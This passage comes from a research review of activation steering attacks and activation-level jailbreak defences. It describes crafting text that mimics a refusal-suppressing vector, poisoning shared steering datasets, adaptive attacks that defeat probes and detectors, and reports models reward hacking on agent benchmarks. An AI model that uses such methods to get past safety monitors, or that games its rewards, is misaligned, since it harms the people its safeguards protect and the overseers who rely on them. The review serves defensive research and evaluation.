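Akar computed the German vector in the usual way, by taking the average activation for German questions with German answers and subtracting the average for the English versions. The chat formatting tokens between the user's question and the model's reply are the same for every question. Akar ran an English question through the model, added the German vector to the activations at these tokens in several layers, and recorded the resulting activations as the target.

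A search program then looked for an ending, a string of tokens placed after the question, that would bring the model's own activations close to the target:

minimise the sum of ‖a(x, s) − t‖² over the chosen layers and formatting tokens

Here x is the question, s is the ending, a(x, s) is the activation they produce together, and t is the recorded target. The search matches activations as the 2016 image experiments did, but the target comes from an edit instead of a photograph. Mishra and colleagues proved that exact matches almost never exist, but a close match is enough for this search. The finished ending can be used by someone who can only give the model inputs.

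The formatting tokens come directly before the reply, so the model has processed the whole question by then. But a match there does not make the two runs identical, because the model can also attend to the ending while writing its reply, and the steered run has no such ending.

### Replies in German

Akar crafted a separate ending for each of 30 English questions. A language-identification program checked whether the reply was in German, and repetitive replies counted as failures. In a second experiment, Akar searched for one ending that would work across 20 questions, then tried it on 30 new ones. The table shows the share of replies in German.

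| Model | Separate ending for each question | Shared ending, original questions | Shared ending, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.7% | 90.0% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 96.7% | 95.0% | 80.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 100% | 95.0% | 96.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | not reported | not reported |

On Gemma-2-2B, Akar also added the vector directly at the formatting tokens, without any crafted text. The model then replied in German to 27 of the same 30 questions (90%), compared with 26 for the separate endings, so in this case the crafted text had almost the same effect as the direct edit.

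Targeting activations worked better than targeting the output. Akar ran the same kind of search for endings that would make the model begin its reply with a German sentence saying it would answer in German. With these endings, 36.7% of Gemma-2-2B's replies and 83.3% of Qwen3-1.7B's were in German. Akar tried only one such sentence, so another might have worked better.

These rates are uncertain because there were only 30 questions. A 95% confidence interval for Gemma's 86.7% runs from about 70% to 95%. Akar also chose the vector's strength based on how well it worked on the same questions, which may have slightly raised the rates for Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-1.7B. At half strength, the rates fell to 53% and 80%, respectively.

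The shared endings transferred unevenly to other models. The endings made for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B each produced German replies to 95% of the original questions on another small model from their own family. The ending made for Gemma-2-2B produced them for 65% on an older Gemma model of similar size. On larger models, the rate was 60% for the Qwen3-1.7B ending on Qwen3-4B and 5% for the Gemma ending on a Gemma model with nine billion parameters.

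Akar got better transfer by having a larger language model rewrite the unreadable ending as fluent text halfway through the search. An ending made this way for Gemma-2-2B produced German replies to 96.7% of new questions on that model and 100% on the nine-billion-parameter one. The activations it produced were about as far from the target as those from the ordinary shared ending, so a closer match can't explain the improvement. A simpler explanation is that the rewritten text contained a written request for German, which a larger model would follow at least as well as a small one.

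### Continuous inputs and the reverse test

Text might fall short because the target is a poor one, or because no available combination of tokens comes close enough to it. To test this, Akar replaced the ending's tokens with vectors that could take any value and gradually adjusted them towards the same target. At half strength, these vectors produced German replies to 96.7% of questions on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 53.3% for text. On Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 93.3% and 80%. Much of the text's shortfall at that strength therefore came from the restriction to tokens, as the difference between optimising pixels and words would suggest.

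At full strength on Qwen3-1.7B, the continuous inputs reached 70%, which was worse than text, because the model often returned an empty reply. Akar suggests the target there was too extreme for the model to turn into words.

Akar found no easy way to convert the continuous vectors into text. Replacing each vector with the nearest vocabulary token gave endings that produced no German replies.

Akar also ran the experiment in reverse on Gemma-2-2B, measuring how each ending, successful or not, changed the activations at the formatting tokens and using that change as a steering vector. When Akar added the average change over all 30 endings to the activations for each question without its ending, the model replied in German to 67% of questions. Doubling the vector raised this to 80%. The endings had therefore moved the activations in a direction that itself causes German replies.

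A vector taken from each question's own ending did worse, at 50%, or 63% when doubled. Averaging probably helps by removing changes specific to one question. The 50% is still surprising, because the ending itself worked on 86.7% of questions, and adding the undoubled difference gives the formatting tokens the same activations at the first edited layer as the ending did. Perhaps the model also uses the ending while it writes. Or the edits may have overshot, because Akar added a difference at several layers and each edit carries into later layers.

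### Refusal gives a weaker result

Akar reversed the refusal direction to target a state in which the model is less likely to refuse. The table shows results for Gemma-2-2B on 22 harmful requests. The first column counts replies that contained nothing from a list of refusal phrases, and the second counts those that HarmBench, a classifier trained to identify harmful replies, judged harmful.

| Method | No refusal phrase | Judged harmful |
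|---|---|---|
| Vector added directly at the formatting tokens | 81.8% | 50.0% |
| Text matched to the vector's activations | 90.9% | 27.3% |
| Text aimed at an output phrase | 36.4% | 13.6% |

The crafted text thus stopped the model from using refusal phrases in 20 of 22 cases, but only six of the replies were harmful. Without crafted text, each of the four models gave harmful replies to between one and three of the requests. On Qwen3-1.7B, which was easier to influence, this method produced nine harmful replies (40.9%) and the search for an output phrase produced 11 (50%). A difference of two replies is too small to establish which method works better on that model.

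Shared endings kept some of their effect on new requests but transferred poorly to other models. In seven of ten tests on other models, at most 10% of replies were harmful. For attacks on a hosted chatbot, success on other models matters more than success on the original model.

Adding the target vector directly produced German replies to 90% of questions but harmful replies to only half of the requests. Akar calls the target a ceiling on what the text can achieve. Even text that imitated the harmful-reply vector perfectly would often fail, which probably explains part of the difference between the two concepts.

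However, text sometimes exceeded the ceiling set by the direct edit. The crafted text avoided refusal phrases slightly more often, and the rewritten German ending did better on Gemma-2-2B. Text can affect the reply in ways the edit does not, because the model also processes the text itself.

### Subspace rerouting and the choice of judge

An earlier method, subspace rerouting, had much higher reported success against refusal. Winninger, Addad and Kapusta (2025) introduced it in *Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* as a search for text that moves a request's activations from the region associated with refusal into the region associated with acceptance. They defined the boundary between the regions in several ways, including with a linear probe and the refusal direction. Across four small models, they reported success rates of 80% to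 91% using the probe and 40% to 95% using the refusal direction.

Akar could not reproduce these rates. Akar scored outputs from the earlier work with the HarmBench classifier and got substantially lower rates, which Akar attributes to the choice of judge. Winninger and colleagues had filtered out explicit refusals, asked a language model to score the remaining replies, and checked unclear cases by hand. Akar also ran the refusal-direction version on Gemma-2-2B. None of the replies contained a refusal phrase, but the HarmBench classifier labelled only 4.5% (one in 22) as harmful. The original paper reports 54% for this version on the same model, though with different requests.

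A reply can avoid refusal phrases without helping anyone do harm. Winninger and colleagues found that longer crafted endings often made models change the subject, and one Llama model answered nearly all requests about bombs with cake recipes promising an explosion of flavours. A check for refusal phrases would count these recipes as successful attacks. Classifiers make mistakes too. One that they describe labelled a joke program harmful although it contained no usable information, and missed a reply that they considered harmful. Success rates from either method therefore don't reliably measure how much harm the replies could do, and comparisons between papers with different judges mean little.

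For German, a program can check whether the search produced the intended behaviour. Some of the difference between the two concepts may therefore reflect how hard it is to define success, as well as to achieve it.

Winninger and colleagues also compared the activations that text and direct edits produce in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. In the later layers, crafted endings left the overall distribution of activations about as close to that of ordinary requests as random endings did, while direct edits kept it clearly separate. An anomaly detector that catches steered activations might therefore miss text with a similar effect on refusal. But random endings are also odd text, and the earlier work on unreadable prompts found that a trained classifier could distinguish the activations of those prompts from those of natural prompts.

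### Why a close match can still fail

In Akar's experiments, the distances to the target shrank in much the same way for German and for refusal, although the replies differed greatly. Winninger and colleagues found a clearer mismatch in one search, where 92 of 160 candidate endings succeeded but the one that best met the search's internal objective failed.

One reason is that the reply, like a linear probe's score, may depend on only a few directions, whereas squared distance weights all directions equally.

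Activations that match at some layers and positions can still differ at others. Winninger and colleagues saw activations cross to the accepting side at one layer but return to the refusing side in later layers, and the model refused. Matching more positions is harder, as expected from the earlier count of prompts and states. When Akar placed the crafted text before the question and tried to match the activations at the question's tokens as well as the formatting tokens, the share of replies in German fell from 60% to 33%.

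The target may also represent something other than the intended behaviour. Akar suggests that the refusal vector may represent avoiding certain phrases more than giving harmful help. In that case, a close match would produce the results in the table.

### The missing comparison with a plain request

Akar's experiments show that unreadable text can have much the same effect as a German steering vector. They don't show whether the text puts the model in an unusual state, because Akar did not compare the activations it produces with those produced by a plain "answer in German". Akar started some searches from "Please answer in German" instead of a meaningless string, which made little difference to the final success rate. But those results are for the endings after the search had changed them, not the original instruction.

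A probe trained on plain requests should also detect crafted text that produces nearly the same activations, but it might miss text whose activations resemble those produced by the steering vector and not those produced by the plain request.

The nearest existing measurements come from Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*. They took replies that a model had written under an instruction and measured how far the instruction had moved the activations for those same words. They then compared this shift with the one that a steering vector causes:

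relative error = ‖instruction's shift − vector's shift‖ / ‖instruction's shift‖

A perfect imitation scores 0, and no steering scores 1. If the instruction shifts an activation by (3, 4), a vector that shifts it by (3, 0) has an error of 4/5, or 0.8. A vector that shifts it in the right direction but twice as far, by (6, 8), scores 1, the same as no steering.

In a three-billion-parameter Llama model with instructions to flatter the user, steering at a single layer gave an error above 1 at that layer. The error fell below 1 in later layers, so these layers partly moved the activations back towards those of an instructed reply. An instruction strongly shifted the activations of some tokens, such as those at sentence boundaries, and barely affected others, while an ordinary steering vector shifts every token's activations equally.

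Heyman and Vandeputte also measured the error between instructions that asked for the same trait in different words, which gives a yardstick for closeness. From layer 10 onwards, a steering method they had trained to copy an instruction's effect came closer to the original instruction than equivalent instructions did. If Akar's endings came as close to "answer in German" as a paraphrase does, it would be hard to argue that they produce a different encoding. If they were much further away but close to the steered activations, that would be good evidence that they do.

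Akar crafted endings only for models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, far smaller than leading chatbots. The search is partly random, and its success varied between random seeds in the runs that Akar repeated, but most results come from a single seed.

Two concepts are also too few to generalise from. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared steering with prompting across five categories of behaviour. Steering scored 90.8 on personality traits, where prompting a Llama model scored 87.9, but only 51.4 on imitating public figures, where prompting scored 89.1. If steering vectors work this unevenly across behaviours, text that imitates them probably will too.

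### Altered datasets that redirect a vector

Crafted text can also influence a steering vector before anyone uses it. Developers calculate vectors from example texts, and some download these texts, or finished vectors, from strangers. Someone who alters a shared dataset can affect the downloader's running model without access to it or its prompts, because the downloader applies the resulting vector.

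The averaging that produces a vector gives some protection. Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering*, replaced or relabelled part of the data for six behaviours in three models. Steering mostly kept its effect until the corruption exceeded 10% to 20% of the examples. Swapped labels show why. If a fraction p of the pairs have their labels reversed, the average difference becomes

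(1 − p)v − pv = (1 − 2p)v

With 20% of labels reversed, the vector keeps its direction and 60% of its length. A developer can make up for the lost length by increasing the steering strength.

Examples of a second behaviour are more dangerous because they can turn the vector as well as shorten it. Anderson and colleagues found that such examples could add an unwanted behaviour with little change to the intended one, so the developer might not notice. One averaging method that gives outliers less weight removed much of the effect. But when the two behaviours were similar, it sometimes gave the good examples less weight instead, which turned the vector further towards the unwanted behaviour.

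Three months later, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues showed in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) that small, deliberately chosen changes of wording can redirect a steering vector. They altered 4% to 6% of the tokens in datasets for four harmless effects: replies in Spanish, French, lowercase or with bold text. Most changes were near-synonyms, such as "poetry" for "poem". Each change moved the average activations slightly, and together they tilted the vector towards a direction that suppresses refusal.

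Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first representing Spanish and the second representing the suppression of refusal. The Spanish examples average (4, 0) and the others average (0, 0), so the steering vector, which is the difference between the averages, is (4, 0). If small changes move the averages to (4, 1) and (0, −1), the vector becomes (4, 2). Its Spanish component is still 4, but it now also suppresses refusal. Its cosine with the refusal-suppression direction rises from 0 to 0.45. In the experiments, this cosine rose from an absolute value of at most 0.10 to between 0.22 and 0.59.

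The researchers tested each effect on Gemma-2-2B and an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. With the altered vectors, the models gave harmful replies to 20% to 55% of harmful requests, an increase of 19 to 51 percentage points over the original vectors. Three language models judged each reply by majority vote, and all three agreed on 96% of them. On harmless requests, the rate at which the vectors produced their declared effect changed by at most 11 points, and the largest changes were improvements. Someone who tested a downloaded "Spanish" vector only on ordinary questions would see it working as advertised. The lowercase vector on Gemma was an exception, because even the original version rarely produced lowercase replies.

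Recalculating the vector from the published texts would not reveal the tampering, because the altered texts do produce the altered vector. A language model asked to look for harmful or tampered entries flagged only 17 of 960 altered texts, although it recognised all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control test.

A better defence is to remove the vector's component along the refusal direction:

v (cleaned) = v − (v · r)r

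Here r is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. In the example, this turns (4, 2) back into (4, 0). In the experiments, it removed an average of 82% of the increase in harmful replies, and the declared effects changed by at most nine points.

Averaging methods that discount outliers assume that most examples are sound, so they might help less here than they did against Anderson and colleagues' corruptions. The search made about 120 changes to 40 texts, with at most five in any one text, so it must have altered more than half of them.

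Aidakhmetov and colleagues also tested an attacker who expects developers to reject vectors that point too far towards suppressing refusal. For lowercase replies on the Llama model, keeping the vector below such a limit removed at least 91% of the increase in harmful replies. But they still aimed only at that one direction, as far as the limit allowed, and did not look for other directions that weaken refusal, which the random-steering experiments of 2025 had shown to exist.

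## 2026: what tests of activation-level defences can and cannot show

Several defences proposed in 2026 do more than check a single direction. They use activations from all of a model's layers, or keep reading them while the model writes its reply. Their developers report high detection rates and few successful attacks, but these results depend heavily on how much access the attacker has and how persistent they are.

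### The new defences

Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, trained models to process a disguised request in the same way as a plain one. Each training pair contains a plain request and a version rewritten to get past the model's safeguards. A frozen copy of the model supplies the activations for the plain version, and training changes the model's weights to minimise

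sum of ‖h_new(disguised) − h_original(plain)‖²

The sum covers every layer and the formatting tokens, typically about six, just before the reply. Unlike activation matching, which changes an input until its activations reach a target, this method changes the model so that many inputs reach the same target.

Shah and colleagues tested five open-weight reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. After training on about 100 pairs, four of the five gave harmful replies to at most 4% of a fixed set of jailbreaks. The researchers also trained an attacking model against each defended model. These attackers succeeded nearly every time against the undefended versions but almost never against three of the defended ones.

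*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that leaves the model unchanged and tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer. At each layer, it ranks 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts by how close their activations are to the new prompt's, and records how far down the ranking the nearest harmless ones appear. An ordinary question has harmless neighbours throughout, so the recorded positions at four layers might be 1, 1, 2 and 1. A disguised harmful request tends to have harmful neighbours at first and move towards harmless ones later, so the positions might be 40, 60, 25 and 2. An anomaly detector trained on harmless prompts flags the second sequence.

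They tested this detector and seven others on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and ten kinds of jailbreak. It had the highest AUROC in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and jailbreak. On Llama 2, its recall was 95% at a false positive rate of 5%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system in which a linear probe reads activations throughout the reply and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate language model trained to recognise requests related to weapons of mass destruction. The system then combines the scores from the probe and the language model. People competing for rewards made about 198,000 attempts to get past it over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of the eight target questions.

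*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) proposed another response-time probe, which reads the first few tokens of the reply and stops the model if they look harmful. In November 2026 Mitra added a note saying that errors in the evaluation code leave the paper's empirical results unsupported. The rest of the paper is unchanged, so its abstract still lists detection rates and model comparisons that Mitra no longer endorses.

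Mitra maintains, on theoretical grounds, that if a defence such as an anomaly detector passes every activation close enough to harmless examples at one layer, it can't catch an attack whose activation lies in that region. This argument doesn't settle whether any text can produce both that activation and a harmful reply.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) concerns a different danger, reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task, for example by copying a solution from memory when told to solve the problem. In September, Goodfire reported reward hacking in 50% to 96% of runs by three open models on three common tests of AI agents. Its researchers subtracted average activations over simple coding examples to find a direction that accompanies this behaviour. They report that their probes caught cases missed by monitors that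 read the models' written reasoning.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, reported these results itself. The runs used ordinary benchmark tasks, so the results concern detection in normal operation, not resistance to inputs crafted to mislead a probe.

### The same model under different kinds of access

Mishra and colleagues compared two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on 572 harmful requests. One had undergone latent adversarial training, which prepares a model for disturbances to its activations. The table shows how often each version failed to refuse.

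| Version | Asked directly | Simple prompt attack | Direct steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| With latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

A tester with input-only access and one with write access would reach much the same conclusion about the original model. They would reach opposite conclusions about the trained model, though each would be right about what they had tested.

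The 91% therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted chatbot. But the 0% under attack comes from one simple method, so it doesn't show what everyone with input-only access could achieve. Prompts written by hand had already got past the Llama model that Sheshadri and colleagues trained this way.

The defence of Shah and colleagues also held up well against text, but in one model, someone with write access to the activations could largely undo it. The researchers averaged the change that training had made to the activations and subtracted it while the model ran. When the subtraction was strong enough, the defended model again complied with most jailbreaks. They did not test attackers who calculate gradients through the defended model, and they acknowledge that such attackers might succeed.

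### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Researchers have tested defences with attacks designed for them since the image experiments of 2017 and 2018. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, shows how much such testing still matters for commercial models. Franco ran automated attacks on Anthropic's Claude models with 7,826 harmful requests. Some attacks used fixed templates, and others searched adaptively, rewriting the prompt in response to the model's replies. The table shows the success rates for the templates and for the most successful adaptive search.

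| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% |
| Adaptive search | 8.52% | 5.02% |

The two rows aren't directly comparable, because Franco tried six templates on each request and counted each as an attempt, whereas a whole adaptive search counted as one. But even if every successful template had worked on a different request, the templates would have succeeded on 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5. The adaptive search's success rate would still have been about 8 times as high for Opus 4.8 and 23 times as high for Fable 5.

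Franco tested whole models through their ordinary text interface, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any activation-level defence. Zhang and colleagues directly compared detectors that read internal signals. They designed a separate attack for each one, assuming the attacker had full knowledge of both the model and the detector. The table gives recall on Llama 2, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of about 5%.

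| Detector | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' detector | 95% | 76% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% |

On the fixed attack, HiddenDetect looks nearly as good as the new detector. Against an attack designed for it, it is almost useless.

Zhang and colleagues report that their detector's recall under adaptive attack averaged 85% across 27 versions of the attack on Llama 2. They counted each of the six versions in which no jailbreak worked as 100% recall. A real attacker would use the best version. Recall was 75% against the version with the highest estimated chance of both producing a harmful reply and escaping detection.

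There is also reason to expect that stronger attacks exist. The detector's score depends on the order of a list, which has no useful gradient, so the attacks had to target an approximation. The same problem made several image defences from 2018 look stronger than they were. The new detector may be more robust than the others, or only harder to attack with gradient-based methods.

Adaptive tests can also reverse the ranking of two defences. Shah and colleagues compared their method, which trains on activations, with training on outputs, which teaches a model to answer the disguised request as the original model answered the plain one. They applied both to prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in text that a model is supposed to treat as data. On one fixed benchmark, attacks on OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B succeeded 4.4% of the time after output training and 29.6% after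 activation training. With the adaptive attacker, the rates were 57.4% after output training and 37.0% after activation training.

The adaptive test used a different benchmark and counted an attack as successful if any of eight attempts worked, so part of the rise comes from the scoring. But the test scored both defences the same way, so someone choosing between them on the fixed benchmark alone would have picked the one that did worse against an adaptive attacker.

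### Results that depend on the model, the layer and the text

The same training can work on one model and fail on another. On Google's small model Gemma-4-E4B, activation consistency training did well against fixed prompt injections, but neither it nor output training withstood the adaptive attacker. Shah and colleagues suggest that other training settings might have helped, though they might also have made the model somewhat less useful.

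Small differences in a probe's design can matter as much. Kramár and colleagues trained two versions of a probe for Gemini on the same short prompts and conversations. The versions differed in their number of heads, the separate parts that each pick out one token. They flagged 0.3% and 1.1% of ordinary short prompts, and neither missed more than 0.4% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. But one flagged 7.8% of harmless long prompts and the other 82%, a difference that would have been hard to predict from tests on short prompts.

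Probes are less accurate on unfamiliar text even when its length is ordinary. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) used examples from 29 public datasets to train probes to recognise malicious requests. The probes were more than 99% accurate on new examples from the same datasets. When the researchers left one dataset out of training and tested on it, average accuracy was between 77% and 81%, depending on which of the five probe designs they used.

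They also measured the effect of ordinary typing errors, which hardly change what a request means to a person. With about three errors per message, a linear probe's recall at a false positive rate of 1% fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so reporting it alone would have made the probe look almost unaffected.

No design was best for every pattern of errors. When the errors were close together, the linear probe, which read a single token, lost 12 points of recall, while a small neural network that averaged over the whole message lost 0.3. When the errors were spread through the message, the linear probe lost about 7 points and the neural network lost 17. David and colleagues cut the linear probe's loss on closely spaced errors from 12 points to 0.6 by temporarily adding a short fixed text after the message. The probe reads the activation there, a few tokens away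 from the errors.

The wording of the added text also affects probe performance. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) tested several wordings on three models, always using a test dataset left out of training. Asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign raised a single-token probe's AUROC by an average of 3.8 points on a Llama model and 3.2 on a Gemma model, but only 0.6 on a Qwen model, where it was already high. Asking for a choice between the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well. The probes may therefore benefit more from the classification format than from any mention of malice.

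An average over datasets can hide a serious failure. In the same experiment, telling the Llama model to read the message carefully barely changed its average score, but it raised the score on two datasets and lowered it on a third from 83 to 63. David and Fomin therefore report each dataset separately.

Which layers a detector reads also affects how well it works. Zhang and colleagues' detector did better with the later half of the layers than with the earlier half, and best with all of them. Cunningham and colleagues likewise found that probes reading fewer layers let more attacks through. Reading every layer leaves an attacker fewer unmonitored places to hide a difference, but the probe may still not have learned to recognise that difference.

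### Refusals that look like robustness

A model that refuses everything would resist every jailbreak. A low attack success rate can therefore come from better recognition of harmful requests, more refusals in general, or both.

In Franco's study, Opus 4.8 answered 91% of the adaptive attempts and Fable 5 answered 56%. Among the prompts that each model answered, the adaptive search succeeded at nearly the same rate, 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Most of Fable 5's advantage under this attack came from answering less often.

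Declining a harmful request is the right response, so Fable 5's refusals are real protection. But the study used only harmful requests, so it didn't measure how often Fable 5 declines harmless ones. Under a simpler attack without feedback, the models' rates still differed widely, at 3.1% and 0.7%, when Franco counted only answered prompts. Fable 5 therefore resists some attacks better for reasons other than its refusal rate.

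Detectors have the same problem with harmless requests that sound dangerous. HSF, one of the older detectors that Zhang and colleagues tested, flagged 5% of ordinary requests and 32% of alarming but harmless ones. Adding such requests to its training data reduced the 32% to 27%, but reduced its recall from 38% to 23%. Zhang and colleagues' own detector flagged only 2% of the alarming requests. But its reference prompts included 200 from the same collection, so the 2% does not show how it would handle harmless requests from an unfamiliar source.

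General ability tests are a poor substitute for measuring unnecessary refusals, as the earlier results for circuit breakers showed. Activation consistency training lowered scores on a general knowledge test by a few points, but that drop is little evidence of how often the model refuses unnecessarily.

### From error rates to numbers of errors

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its detector has 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The detector flags 950 harmful requests (1,000 × 0.95) and 99,990 harmless ones (9,999,000 × 0.01), so about 99% of its flags are false alarms. At the 5% false positive rate that Zhang and colleagues used, the detector would flag about 500,000 harmless requests.

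A much larger share of flags is correct when the behaviour is common. If an agent cheats in half of its runs, the lowest rate that Goodfire measured, about 99% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Error rates that are too high for screening a chatbot's users may therefore be adequate for finding faulty training tasks.

Retries make the misses matter more. If a detector misses 5% of harmful requests and someone makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of at least one miss is

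1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An attacker who made 20 independent attempts would have a 64% chance of getting past a detector with 95% recall at least once. Even then, the model may refuse or answer badly.

The attempts are unlikely to be independent. A probe gives the same score every time it reads the same activations, so repeating a request word for word doesn't help an attacker. Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose half of them never succeed and the other half have a 10% chance on each attempt. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker succeeds within 20 attempts is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰), or about 44%.

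Feedback, by contrast, makes a miss more likely because the attacker can learn from each failure. If the miss rate rises by one percentage point per attempt, from 5% on the first to 24% on the twentieth, the chance of at least one miss is about 96%. In 2025, Blandfort and Graham gave GPT-5 feedback on a probe's decisions, and it improved much faster than in this example.

Franco found that the adaptive attacks usually succeeded within one or two refinements and gained little from more. One of the searches could take up to 12 steps. If each of those steps had an independent 5% chance of success, only about a fifth of the successes would come in the first two. The results suggest that requests differ a lot in how easily they get through, with some seeming easy and many of the others resisting repeated attempts.

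Zhang and colleagues estimated how often an attack both produces a harmful reply and escapes detection by multiplying the two rates, which assumes that they are independent. In one case, 72% of attacks succeeded and 24% escaped detection, giving an estimate of 17%. The true figure could be anywhere from 0%, if every attack that escaped detection failed, to 24%, if every one succeeded. Counting the attacks that did both would give the actual figure.

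### What a credible report would state

A reader who wants to know whether a result applies elsewhere needs at least the following information:

- what access the attackers had, with separate results for input-only access, knowledge of the weights and write access
- how much effort they made, including the number of attempts, the time spent, the feedback they received and their skill
- which layers and token positions the defence uses, and how the results change with other choices
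- the false positive rate on harmless text from sources absent from the training data, including text that sounds dangerous
- how well the model performs ordinary tasks with the defence in place, and how useful its replies are after a successful attack
- who or what judged the replies, and by what rule.

Tests can easily underestimate how much effort an attacker will make. Participants in Anthropic's reward programme found no attack on an earlier version of its system that drew fully detailed answers to all the target questions. Expert testers outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Attackers also improve over time. Fable 5.1's higher failure rate, 8.75% under adaptive search, may partly reflect a stronger attacker, because Franco tested it with a newer attacking model than the one used on Fable 5.

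Even a large test can leave a wide margin of error if few attacks succeed. Cunningham and colleagues report 0.005 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts for the system with the probe, compared with 0.019 for their oldest system. The first rate is based on a single vulnerability. A 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028, which includes the oldest system's rate.

The choice of judge can change a result more than the choice of defence. Franco had five language models from different companies review 6,840 replies that the attack software had marked as harmful. One model judged 66.5% of them harmful, and another only 20%. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of the five models judged the reply harmful. In one set of attacks, 94% of the marked replies met this standard, and in another only 15.5% did.

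Publishing the code and individual results lets others check all of this. Mitra's correction concerned errors in the evaluation code that no amount of detail about access or layers would have revealed.

### The case for imperfect monitors

An imperfect monitor is still useful to developers if it catches some of what their other safeguards miss and its drawbacks are acceptable.

Cunningham and colleagues compared probes with language models on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to get past Anthropic's safeguards. The scores of a probe and a separate language model were less closely related than those of two language models, which suggests that the probe and the language model made more independent mistakes. Combining the probe with a small language model let fewer attacks through than combining two language models. The researchers chose how to weight the scores using the same data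 they tested on, which inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

These were fixed attacks, but an attacker who targets both parts of a system might find inputs that fool both, as happened with combined image detectors in 2017.

Using the probe as a first filter also makes its false alarms much less disruptive, because they trigger a second check rather than an immediate refusal. In a month-long trial on real traffic, Anthropic's probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal. The system needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier one that ran a language model on every exchange.

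Kramár and colleagues found a similar advantage for Gemini. A probe that passed 8% of cases to a language model made fewer weighted errors than the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide. They also state that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks. They present probes as an addition to other measures, such as those that act on a user's account.

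Getting past a monitor can make the model less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues measured this for two attacks of a kind that had worked against an earlier system. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally but 32% and 49% under the two attacks. The gap between the two attacks is a reason for caution, since a better attack might reduce performance less.

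In the earlier example, someone with 20 independent attempts had a 64% chance of evading detection at least once. If the service closed the account after three flags, that chance would fall to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Someone who practised on an open-weight model or opened several accounts could improve those odds. The rule would also affect innocent users, because at a 1% false positive rate a person who sends 300 harmless requests would be flagged three times on average.
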